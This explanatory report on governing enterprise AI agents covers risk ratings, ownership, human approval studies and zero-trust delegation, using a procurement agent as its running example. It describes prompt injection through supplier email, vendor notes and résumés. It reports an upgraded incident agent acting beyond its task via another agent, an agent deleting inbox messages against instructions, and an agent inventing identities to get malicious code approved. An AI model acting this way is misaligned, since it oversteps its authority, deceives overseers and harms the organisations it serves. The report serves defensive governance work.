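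The gates are also the same for every agent, whatever is at stake. An agent that handles 400 purchases a month could get nearly 20 of them wrong and still qualify as Senior, which may be acceptable for stationery but is too many for machine parts. Adversarial testing becomes compulsory only at the Principal level. A Senior agent needs a penetration test (a simulated break-in), but the test might not include hostile text in the emails the agent reads.

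The Cloud Security Alliance offers one supporting case, in which an unnamed healthcare IT team started an agent as an Intern and promoted it to Junior after two weeks. Staff went on to approve more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. But a person was still approving every action at the end of the account, so the case provides no evidence about agents that act alone.

### Rating the procurement agent

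Suppose the company removes the procurement agent's power to approve payments and changes nothing else. The agent then prepares each purchase, and a buyer approves it.

| Method | With power to approve payments | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's factors | High impact: money, confidential contracts, actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood raised by outside email and a task of several steps | Lower impact on money, same impact on contract data and outgoing email. Likelihood slightly lower, because a person now decides on payments |
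| Clinton's four questions | Reads untrusted email. Approves payments and sends email. Blast radius covers funds and contract terms. Observability depends on the logs | Still reads untrusted email. Sends email. Blast radius is mostly contract terms. Same observability |
| Agentic Trust Framework | Senior, after at least six weeks at lower levels | Junior for purchases, but still Senior for replies it sends without approval |

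The change is an improvement under all three methods, because the agent can now do less harm before a person steps in, but the agent is still not low-risk under any of them. It can still read private data, take in outside text and send data out, so an attacker might get it to send one supplier's prices to another. Limiting the agent to drafting replies would close the most obvious route. Clinton recommends that default for a personal agent that handles email and also takes in web search results.

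Companies have to judge how much the remaining risk matters. IMDA's factors have no weights, so a company that fears fraud could lower its rating a lot, while one that fears losing its negotiating position could leave it almost unchanged. Clinton's reviewers would have to decide whether email from a supplier the company has used for ten years counts as untrusted. It should, because an attacker may have taken over the supplier's mailbox, but a busy reviewer could easily decide otherwise. With the Agentic Trust Framework, the result depends on whether someone notices that sending a reply is also an action.

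The same level name can refer to very different amounts of autonomy, so a rating should describe what the person overseeing the agent does. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises the British agency's three settings as human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Heaton seems to use "on the loop" for an agent whose every step a person approves, while Clinton uses it for an agent that people can watch as it works.

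### Should companies allow only low-risk tasks?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. That would rule out the procurement agent even without its payment power, because it reads confidential contracts. The agencies give this advice because agent security is hard to verify. They warn that small changes in wording can change the results of security tests, that the tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. Until testing and standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

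Clinton argues that when a security team refuses to approve agents, the result is "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents to company systems without telling anyone. The company then has no records of what those agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He therefore thinks the company should approve agents once it has limited the worst they can do, and knowingly accept the remaining risk. He is equally critical of approving agents without controls, which he expects to cause incidents.

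The two positions are closer than they first appear. The agencies don't demand zero risk, and they also recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases. They advise requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. In May, the NCSC, which co-wrote the joint guidance, published its own advice encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Its August advice responded to several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. That advice recommended isolation, oversight and tight access for autonomous agents, but did not tell organisations to stop using them.

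Clinton and the agencies still differ over agents like this one, whose task is sensitive but whose access a company could limit. Clinton offers no data for the claim that refusal drives unsanctioned use, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells agents. The agencies don't estimate what happens inside an organisation that follows their advice.

Whether refusing agent projects reduces harm depends largely on the share of refused projects that employees carry out anyway (*s*) and how many times as harmful an unsanctioned agent is, on average, as an approved one with limits (*k*). If an approved project causes one unit of expected harm, a refused one causes *s* × *k* units, so refusal reduces harm only when *s* × *k* is less than 1. For example, if unsanctioned agents are four times as harmful, refusal reduces harm only if fewer than a quarter of the refused projects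 go ahead. This calculation ignores the agents' benefits, which would count in favour of approval.

Companies could estimate *s* by comparing network and login records from before and after a ban. Surveys would be less reliable, since employees have reason to hide tools they aren't supposed to use. Estimating *k* would take incident records from many companies, with near misses included because serious incidents are rare.

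The answer probably differs by type of agent. An employee can connect a personal assistant to a mailbox in minutes, so a ban may just lead employees to hide their assistants. Few employees can give an agent its own authority to approve payments in the finance system, so the company can expect a ban on the procurement agent to hold. Clinton's argument is therefore strong for personal assistants and much weaker for the procurement agent.

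### The upgrade that changed an agent's behaviour

Clinton's article describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with technical incidents. When something breaks at 2 a.m., an engineer has to open a chat channel, call in the right people and keep records while looking for the cause. Anthropic automated much of this with its model Claude. The agent could read production logs, which contained no personal data, use Slack, and draft a review of the incident afterwards.

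The agent did well on the four questions. Reviewers counted the logs and internal Slack messages as trusted content. The agent could write only new documents and Slack messages, and could not edit or delete anything or change permissions. The worst outcome the reviewers could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. The company's security logs recorded every action, and the reviewers expected anything unusual to show up there within minutes.

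In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the root cause in an error report before the human engineer arrived. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that it had finished its assigned task and considered fixing the problem itself. It had no access to the code, but another agent on Slack did, so it messaged that agent to ask for a fix. The second agent wrote one and submitted it for review, and a person checked it before it went into production.

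Anthropic's staff reconstructed this from the logs afterwards. Clinton says the worst possible result was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. Agents at Anthropic now routinely work together this way during incidents.

The case supports Clinton's conclusion that companies should limit what an agent can access and do, and not rely on what they believe its model can't do. He also concludes that the controls worked, which is true but a little generous. The human review that kept the fix out of production until someone had checked it was a control on the coding agent, but the assessment of the incident agent had listed Slack messages as a minor kind of output when one could start a code change. That route was open as soon as both agents were on Slack, though the older model hadn't used it.

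By Clinton's account, this agent also took in no untrusted content, so its agent-specific risk was near zero on his first question. That is debatable, because production logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as the web addresses they requested, and an attacker can put instructions in that text.

### When to redo a rating

A company should redo an agent's rating whenever it changes the model. IMDA lists model updates among the triggers for a review, along with new tools, changes in the business, odd behaviour and new regulation. It suggests a light review for small prompt edits and possibly a full one for a new model or more autonomy. RuleMesh reports that the Agentic Trust Framework is stricter and resets an agent's evaluation entirely when its model changes.

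A full reset is safe but may be unworkable. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to go from Intern to Principal. If a reset means starting again as an Intern, a company that updates its models every quarter (13 weeks) would never have a Principal agent. It might put off updates to protect its agents' status and keep running older models that are easier to trick.

It is better to rate an agent as if its model would use everything it can access. That rating depends on the agent's permissions and connections, so most of it still applies after a model upgrade. After each upgrade, the company can run the new model with a small group of users and compare its actions with the old model's before giving more users access again. The risk owner would still have to accept the new result.

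A change outside an agent can also make a new risk rating necessary, as happened with the incident agent. Adding a coding agent to Slack increased the blast radius of every agent that could post there. An annual review would miss this, and Clinton considers even a quarterly review of the risk register too slow. At a minimum, a company needs a list of which agents can message which others, and a rule that both agents are rated again whenever a connection is added to the list.

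### What a risk score can hide

Many companies turn ratings into numbers by scoring impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. The result looks more precise than it is. Suppose each step in impact means ten times the harm and each step in likelihood means three times the chance. An agent with impact 5 and likelihood 1 would rank equally with an agent with impact 1 and likelihood 5, since both score 5, but the first agent's expected harm is more than 100 times as large. Estimating losses in money avoids this particular error but needs figures that few companies have.

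Likelihood is the less dependable part of the score, because agents are too new for reliable incident rates and attackers change their methods once a defence works. Clinton's method copes with this fairly well because it doesn't use probabilities. Reviewers ask whether an attacker can reach the agent and what would happen next. But the method gives little help in choosing between two agents with the same blast radius, one of which may be far more likely to fail.

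Scores also miss risks that arise only when agents interact. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents do their jobs, but the customer is promised a refund that the company doesn't pay. IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as companies combine agents, so tests of each agent alone can't predict what they will do together.

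The company could create this problem while trying to make the procurement agent safer. Suppose it moves the payment power to a second agent that reads only internal messages. The procurement agent still reads untrusted email but can no longer pay anyone, and the payment agent seems to take in nothing untrusted. Rated separately, both look safer than the original agent. But if the payment agent acts on messages from the procurement agent, an instruction planted in an email can pass between them and trigger a payment, as it could before the split.

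Taint tracing would reveal this, because it follows the supplier's email through to the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which analysts start from a loss they want to prevent and work back through the interactions that could cause it. Both methods take more effort than filling in a form for each agent, and a company with hundreds of agents could probably use them only for the groups that handle money or sensitive data.

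## Ownership and human approval

A risk rating has no effect on an agent unless somebody has the authority to limit the agent, stop it or accept the remaining risk. Companies name owners who are responsible for an agent for as long as it exists, and require the agent to get a person's approval before it takes certain actions.

### The register and the owners

A company can only assign owners to agents it knows about, so it needs a register of all its agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends a register, a business owner and a technical owner as part of the minimum governance for small and medium-sized companies. It also recommends a one-page charter for each agent that covers its purpose, data, tools, forbidden actions and shutdown procedure. It is a position paper with no new data, but this part of its advice takes little effort to follow.

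The business owner is the agent's risk owner. For the procurement agent, this is probably the head of purchasing. The technical owner is an engineer who can change the agent's tools and permissions or stop it. The two owners should be different people, because the head of purchasing can't tell whether an access token is too broad, and the engineer has no authority to put the purchasing budget at risk.

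Both owners usually want the agent to launch, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should check the rating and the controls. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides the work roughly this way for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner answers for responsible use, a technology risk team assesses the risks, a development team builds and monitors the agent, and staff check the drafts before using them. The risk team seems to have only an advisory role. If an owner can overrule the reviewer, the company should at least record each override and the reason for it.

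Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, adds that the company should record who approved an agent and which credentials it holds. An entry for the procurement agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare quotations with contracts, approve purchases under $10,000, reply to suppliers |
| Business owner | Head of purchasing, with a named deputy |
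| Technical owner | Lead engineer for finance systems, with a named deputy |
| Independent reviewer | Technology risk manager, outside both teams |
| Credentials | Its own accounts for the finance system, mailbox and contract repository |
| Needs a person's approval | New suppliers, changed bank details, prices above contract |
| Sign-off expires | After 12 months, or when the model, tools or connections change |
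| Shutdown | Who can stop it, and who finishes the purchases in progress |

IMDA would accept an agent identity that the company ties to a department or a supervising agent. That is too loose for ownership, because an agent can't accept risk, and naming only a department doesn't tell staff whom to call at night. Goli suggests separate owners for identity, authorisation, enforcement and logging. Specialists may well run those controls better, but one person still has to answer for the agent as a whole.

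### The procurement agent from proposal to retirement

Suppose a purchasing manager proposes the agent because buyers spend much of their week comparing quotations. The technical owner lists the access it needs, and the reviewer rates it as high-risk. They agree to limit its payments to $10,000 and to suppliers already on file. The head of purchasing then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If she can only approve contracts up to $100,000, someone more senior should decide whether to accept a possible $1 million loss from an agent. Clinton writes that Anthropic uses a live risk register and an executive risk council to bring new risk scores to people with the authority to accept those risks.

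When a company first uses an AI agent for purchasing, a buyer approves every purchase. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that researchers at Amazon Web Services compare this stage to a new employee's probation. The company gives the agent more autonomy once it has proved reliable, and can take that autonomy back.

Two years later the head of purchasing resigns. The agent has its own accounts, so it keeps buying after IT closes hers, and nobody is answerable for the purchases. If the agent had run under her account, IT would have had to choose between stopping it in the middle of a purchase and leaving a former employee's account open.

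A company can prevent this by linking the register to its personnel records, so that a resignation triggers an alert to the deputy and the technical owner. The deputy takes over on the leaving date. The new head of purchasing gets perhaps 30 days to read the entry and accept the risk in writing. If she doesn't, the agent can no longer make payments and only prepares purchases. She must be free to refuse, because a forced signature isn't evidence that the risk is acceptable.

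When the company retires the agent, the technical owner needs a tested procedure for halting it, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions, as Goli recommends. If a credential is not revoked, someone who steals it can still use it. For the procurement agent, someone also has to read the mailbox, because suppliers will keep writing to it, and check whether other agents still rely on the agent's output.

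### Model developers, vendors, deployers and users

Most companies don't make every part of their agents. In IMDA's account, a model developer trains the model, a platform provider supplies the software for building agents, a system provider builds the agent, and tooling providers connect it to other systems. The deployer puts the agent into use, and end users work with it. A company that builds its own procurement agent is both system provider and deployer.

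IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. This makes sense because the deployer chooses the task and the access, and a model developer can't know which of a company's contracts are confidential. But an outside vendor may control how the agent stores data and what it logs. IMDA therefore tells deployers to set terms for security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask for records of tool use and narrowly limited keys. If the vendor can't provide these, the company can choose another product or keep sensitive data away from the agent.

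By default, the drug company MSD confines each agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's system, because the vendor may never have tested what the agent does elsewhere.

Whether the company or an employee is responsible for an agent's actions depends partly on whose identity the agent uses. Clinton describes a spectrum from an agent with its own account and a single job to a personal agent run by an employee, who answers for the outcome as for anything else done with their credentials. Accountability becomes ambiguous in the middle, where an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. For example, an agent left running overnight under a buyer's login might order the wrong parts. The buyer authorised the agent but never saw the order. A company can settle this in advance, for example by making users responsible for their instructions and the business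 owner responsible for unattended actions. It would then need logs that separate the agent's actions from the user's.

### Legal duties of boards and deployers

Article 20 of NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, requires the management bodies of covered organisations to approve cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. Their members must take training, and EU countries must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the rules. The directive mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and food. It has no separate rules for AI agents, but the required measures must address the risk from any agent that can reach a covered organisation's systems. A board can leave a procurement agent to the head of purchasing, but it must itself approve the security measures that apply to the agent.

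Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the main duties of deployers and applies only to high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

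These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The procurement agent probably falls outside Article 26, because buying goods from companies isn't a listed use. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall inside it. The Act classifies AI by the harm it could do to people's safety and rights, so an agent that could empty a company's bank account can still be low-risk in law. Koch and Wellbrock also point to Article 4, which required deployers to ensure that staff who operate AI understand it well enough. They wrote in June, before the amendment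 took effect, so companies should check the current wording.

### Agents that nobody registered

Shadow AI, which Clinton calls shadow adoption, is the use of AI without the company's approval. Security teams can look for it in the list of outside apps connected to work accounts, network traffic to AI providers, and expense claims for subscriptions. These checks miss an employee who photographs a contract and gives it to an agent on a private phone. Asking employees may reveal more, provided the company registers what they disclose and doesn't punish them for it.

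One explanation for shadow AI is that approval takes too long. AWS's researchers interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and, according to Markovic, found that companies were applying reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. Clinton also blames slow official routes for most shadow AI. At Anthropic, compliance staff, who aren't engineers, built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see them.

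The argument is plausible, but it rests on executives' impressions, and AWS, like Anthropic, earns more when companies approve AI faster. Approval speed may also be only part of the problem, because providing approved tools evidently hadn't ended unapproved use at Boston University. Its chief information officer, quoted in the AWS research, estimates that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some through the university's systems and some "going rogue".

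A company could test the claim by speeding up approval in some departments first and counting the unregistered agents it finds in each department. A quick route for low-risk agents, like the one MSD uses, is worth having whatever the result because it leaves reviewers more time for agents that can spend money.

### Which actions need approval, and what the approver sees

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users can add their own limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a software gate for applying such rules, which first blocks every action on a deny list, then allows every action on an allow list, and sends only the rest to a person.

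The approval requirement has to be enforced outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default when the approver can't be reached.

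Approvers can still make bad decisions if the request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the procurement agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

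Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
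| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The combined statement beat the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but that advantage is uncertain because the interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe, so a buyer who sees one bad request a month would probably do worse.

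The better screen takes little extra time, though. At the speeds in the table, a buyer who approves 400 purchases a month would spend about two more hours a month with the combined statement than with the short description. For the procurement agent, the statement should include recent orders from the same supplier, so that the buyer can see when a $30,000 purchase has been split into four.

### Why approval gets worse with use

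People approve most of what agents ask to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. They approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

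A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic has since published a more direct test. In August it announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default. According to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, a research supplier paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

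Anthropic had a commercial reason to make human approval look bad, because it was justifying a switch to its own automated check. The software vendor Unless, in *Approval is not oversight* (2026), thinks it had less reason than anyone. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. But these objections don't easily explain such a large gap, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

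Anthropic's figures from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found seriously harmful actions that users hadn't clearly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Some users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear.

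Having people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help them supervise an agent. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison. Still, it seems fairly clear that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that never wants the procurement agent to change bank details should block that action outright.

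Confidence is also a poor sign that someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect which the visible tests missed. Participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the work was correct at four or five out of five. Most had done some extra checking, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check itself.

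Participants caught half of the hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI agents did not. This fits IMDA's advice to choose approvers who know the subject. For the procurement agent, an experienced buyer is probably a better approver than the office's most enthusiastic AI user.

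An attacker can also make the agent mislead the person supervising it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents, such as choosing a job candidate after a hidden note in a résumé had influenced the agent's advice. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. The participants, like most employees, were trying to finish a task and hadn't been asked to look for deception. In some scenarios technical experts did worse, because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its output. Goli describes a British government evaluation in which an agent invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

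Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens also discourage corrections, because approving takes one click while refusing means writing an explanation and redoing the work.

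Companies should therefore count approval as a partial control when they calculate residual risk. The share of bad actions that people stopped ranged from 13.6% in Anthropic's test to about 76% with the best of Hossain and colleagues' screens. Neither test took place in a purchasing department, but a company can measure its own rate by planting bad requests. IMDA treats very short response times and low rejection rates as warning signs. Both are easier to measure but ambiguous, because an approver who responds quickly and rejects little may be supervising a good agent.

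Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may also help. 华尔街见闻 reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want something different, so the figure doesn't show that they spot danger better when reviewing plans. A plan can also give false comfort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. If a buyer approves an agent's purchasing plan for the week, software still has to check that each purchase matches it.

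### What surveys of ownership measure

Surveys suggest that many companies lack basic AI governance. Markovic reports that in an AWS-commissioned survey of European businesses, 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use and 10% had a data governance strategy. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish a person's activity from an agent's. Those organisations would struggle to hold an agent's owner to account because they couldn't establish whether the agent or an employee had acted.

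These figures measure how mature a company's governance is, or how confident respondents are in it, not how many incidents it has. Comparing maturity scores at companies with and without a named owner for AI security wouldn't show whether having an owner improves security, because many maturity questionnaires award points for naming one. Companies that name owners are also likely to be larger and to spend more on security, so a lower incident rate among them could have another cause.

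## Zero trust: agent identity and delegated authority

When a company can't tell an agent's actions from an employee's, the problem usually lies in the accounts and keys it gives to software. Most of the frameworks compared earlier recommend fixing this partly with zero trust, an approach that checks every access request. Zero trust is older than AI agents, and its designers were mainly responding to remote work, personal devices and cloud services.

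### Where zero trust came from

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide numbered SP 800-207, compares companies' older network defenses to airport security. Passengers pass one checkpoint on the way to the gates, and after that everyone counts as screened. On a company network, the checkpoint is a firewall. An attacker who gets past it, perhaps with a stolen password, can then move from system to system with little to stop them.

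The US Department of Defense and its information systems agency proposed an early alternative called "black core", which shifted protection from the edge of the network to individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a device because of its network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at Forrester, the research firm behind the AEGIS framework. By 2020 the idea had become NIST guidance, under which organisations should assume an attacker is already inside.

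The guide has seven tenets, which Rose and colleagues describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The "subjects" that request access include applications and other non-human entities, so the guide also covers agents.

| Tenet | Applied to agents |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect | Unchanged. An agent's tools and memory are resources too |
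| Secure all communication, whatever network it comes from | Unchanged. This includes messages between agents |
| Grant access one session at a time, with least privilege | Needs reinterpretation: an agent's aims can change within a session |
| Decide on access by a dynamic policy that can include observed behaviour | Needs reinterpretation: an agent's normal behaviour varies more |
| Monitor the security of all devices and other assets | Needs reinterpretation: the model, prompt and tools matter as well |
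| Authenticate and authorise strictly before allowing access | Needs reinterpretation: agents can't use login methods made for people |
| Collect information and use it to improve security | Mostly unchanged. Logs should also name the person the agent acts for |

A buyer who logs in to the finance system and approves three invoices probably has the same purpose at the third as at the first. An agent doing the same task may read an email between the second and the third and start following instructions in it. Rose and colleagues accept that a check made "sometime recently" may be enough for a session, but for agents the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

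An agent's behaviour is also harder to interpret than an employee's. A buyer who downloads 400 contracts on a Sunday night looks suspicious, but an agent might do it because someone asked for a comparison of payment terms. A company could set a baseline of normal behaviour for each type of task, though that takes more work than setting one per account.

A company can check whether a laptop's software is up to date. The nearest equivalent for agents is attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. Attestation would expose a tampered program but not a prompt injection, because the injected text changes what the model reads without changing the code.

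Multi-factor authentication fits agents worst of all. An agent has no fingerprint or phone, so it needs a different kind of proof.

### Why shared accounts and borrowed logins fail

A non-human identity is an account, key or certificate that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies have had them for decades, usually as service accounts, and several programs often share one. For example, the procurement agent, an invoice script and a reporting tool might all use an account called finance-service. If the log shows that finance-service approved a $9,800 payment, nobody can tell which program did it. The account also needs the combined permissions of all three programs, so the reporting tool can pay suppliers. If the security team suspects the agent, it may hesitate to close the account because that would also stop the invoices and reports.

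An agent that uses a buyer's login can open everything she can, including her private mailbox, even though it needs only a few contracts. The log also records the agent's actions under her name. In its August post, NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who carried out an action, which matters especially for payments and health records.

Many agents also run on static credentials, which are long-lived passwords, keys or tokens that work for anyone who obtains them. NIST notes that developers often use them because they are the fastest way to get a prototype running, then leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents make this habit more dangerous because they read files as part of their work. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access.

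### A separate identity for each agent

The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity. The agent's software holds a private key and never sends it to anyone. To prove the agent's identity, the software signs a message with that key, and the other system checks the signature against a matching public certificate. An eavesdropper who copies the signed message still doesn't have the key.

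A new agent needs a way to get its certificate, and putting a password in its configuration file would bring back the original problem. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving cryptographic identities to running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When the procurement agent starts, SPIRE inspects the process, for example by checking which machine and container it is running in. If the result matches an entry that an administrator made beforehand, SPIRE issues a certificate in the agent's name, often valid for an hour or less, and renews it while the agent runs.

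The company also needs a trusted registry that its systems can check automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends linking each identity in the registry to an authorised role, refusing any agent or key that isn't listed, and regularly comparing the list with the agents that are running. The ownership register could serve as this registry if certificate details were added. The company can then use SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across several systems, to create each agent's accounts when it enters service and remove them when it is retired.

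Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If nobody notices the theft, someone who copies a one-year key at a random moment can use it for six months on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. But an attacker who stays inside the agent's machine can copy each new token as it arrives. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) as a defense against many kinds of token theft. It ties a token to a private key, so the token is useless without the key. At Anthropic, according to Clinton, a proxy adds the real credentials to requests after they leave the agent's environment, so they can't be stolen from there.

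Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. The receiving system can check with the issuer on every request, which stops a cancelled token at once but adds a delay and makes every system depend on the issuer. If it checks only the signature and expiry date, a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. A company might reasonably use the slower check for payments and the faster one for reading a product catalogue. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the token guidelines that NIST finalised in September cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, and are intended for government agencies and cloud providers.

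Few companies are used to acting at this speed. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a buyer asks the procurement agent to fetch contract 2041 with the supplier Norwood Steel. The agent gives the job to a sub-agent that handles documents. Neither agent should receive the buyer's full access, and the log should show that the request came from her.

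The buyer logs in through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one trusted service confirm a person's identity to other applications. It builds on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a system without sharing the user's password. After login, the company's authorisation server issues an access token, which the buyer's browser presents to the procurement agent. The token is a short signed record that any system can read, and any change to it makes the signature invalid.

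The agent then uses OAuth token exchange, an extension published in 2020. It sends the authorisation server the buyer's token, to show whom it is acting for, and its own credential, to identify itself. The server checks that both are valid, that the buyer may read the contract, and that the company allows this agent to act for buyers. It then issues a narrower token. The agent passes this to the sub-agent, which repeats the exchange with its own credential and gets a token for one document.

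| Contents | Buyer's token | Procurement agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for | The buyer herself | The buyer | The buyer |
| Who is acting | The buyer | Procurement agent | Document sub-agent, after the procurement agent |
| Who may accept it | Procurement agent | Document sub-agent | Contract repository |
| What it permits | Read contracts, prepare orders, approve purchases | Read contracts with Norwood Steel | Read contract 2041 |
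| Expires after | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

Basic OAuth permissions are often as broad as "read contracts". To limit a permission to a single supplier or document, the company can use Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST points to for this purpose.

The sub-agent reaches the repository through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Under a June 2025 revision of MCP's rules, the agent's software must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and must not forward the tokens it receives to systems behind it. Otherwise a malicious tool could collect an agent's token and use it elsewhere. These rules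 are optional, though, and tools running on the same machine as the agent normally take their credentials from local settings, where static keys tend to accumulate.

The resulting log might look like this:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | Login service | Buyer logged in with password and security key |
| 10:03:15 | Authorisation server | Procurement agent, for buyer: may read Norwood Steel contracts |
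| 10:03:16 | Authorisation server | Document sub-agent, after procurement agent, for buyer: may read contract 2041 |
| 10:03:17 | Contract repository | Document sub-agent, for buyer: read contract 2041 |
| 10:03:19 | Contract repository | Document sub-agent, for buyer: asked for contract 2066, refused |

An investigator can see from the last line that the sub-agent tried to open a second contract, but not why. It may have followed a cross-reference in contract 2041 or an instruction that someone planted there. To find out, the company would have to keep the agent's prompts and outputs under the same task number as these entries.

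With this arrangement, the sub-agent can use only the access that the buyer has, that the company allows the agents, and that the task needs:

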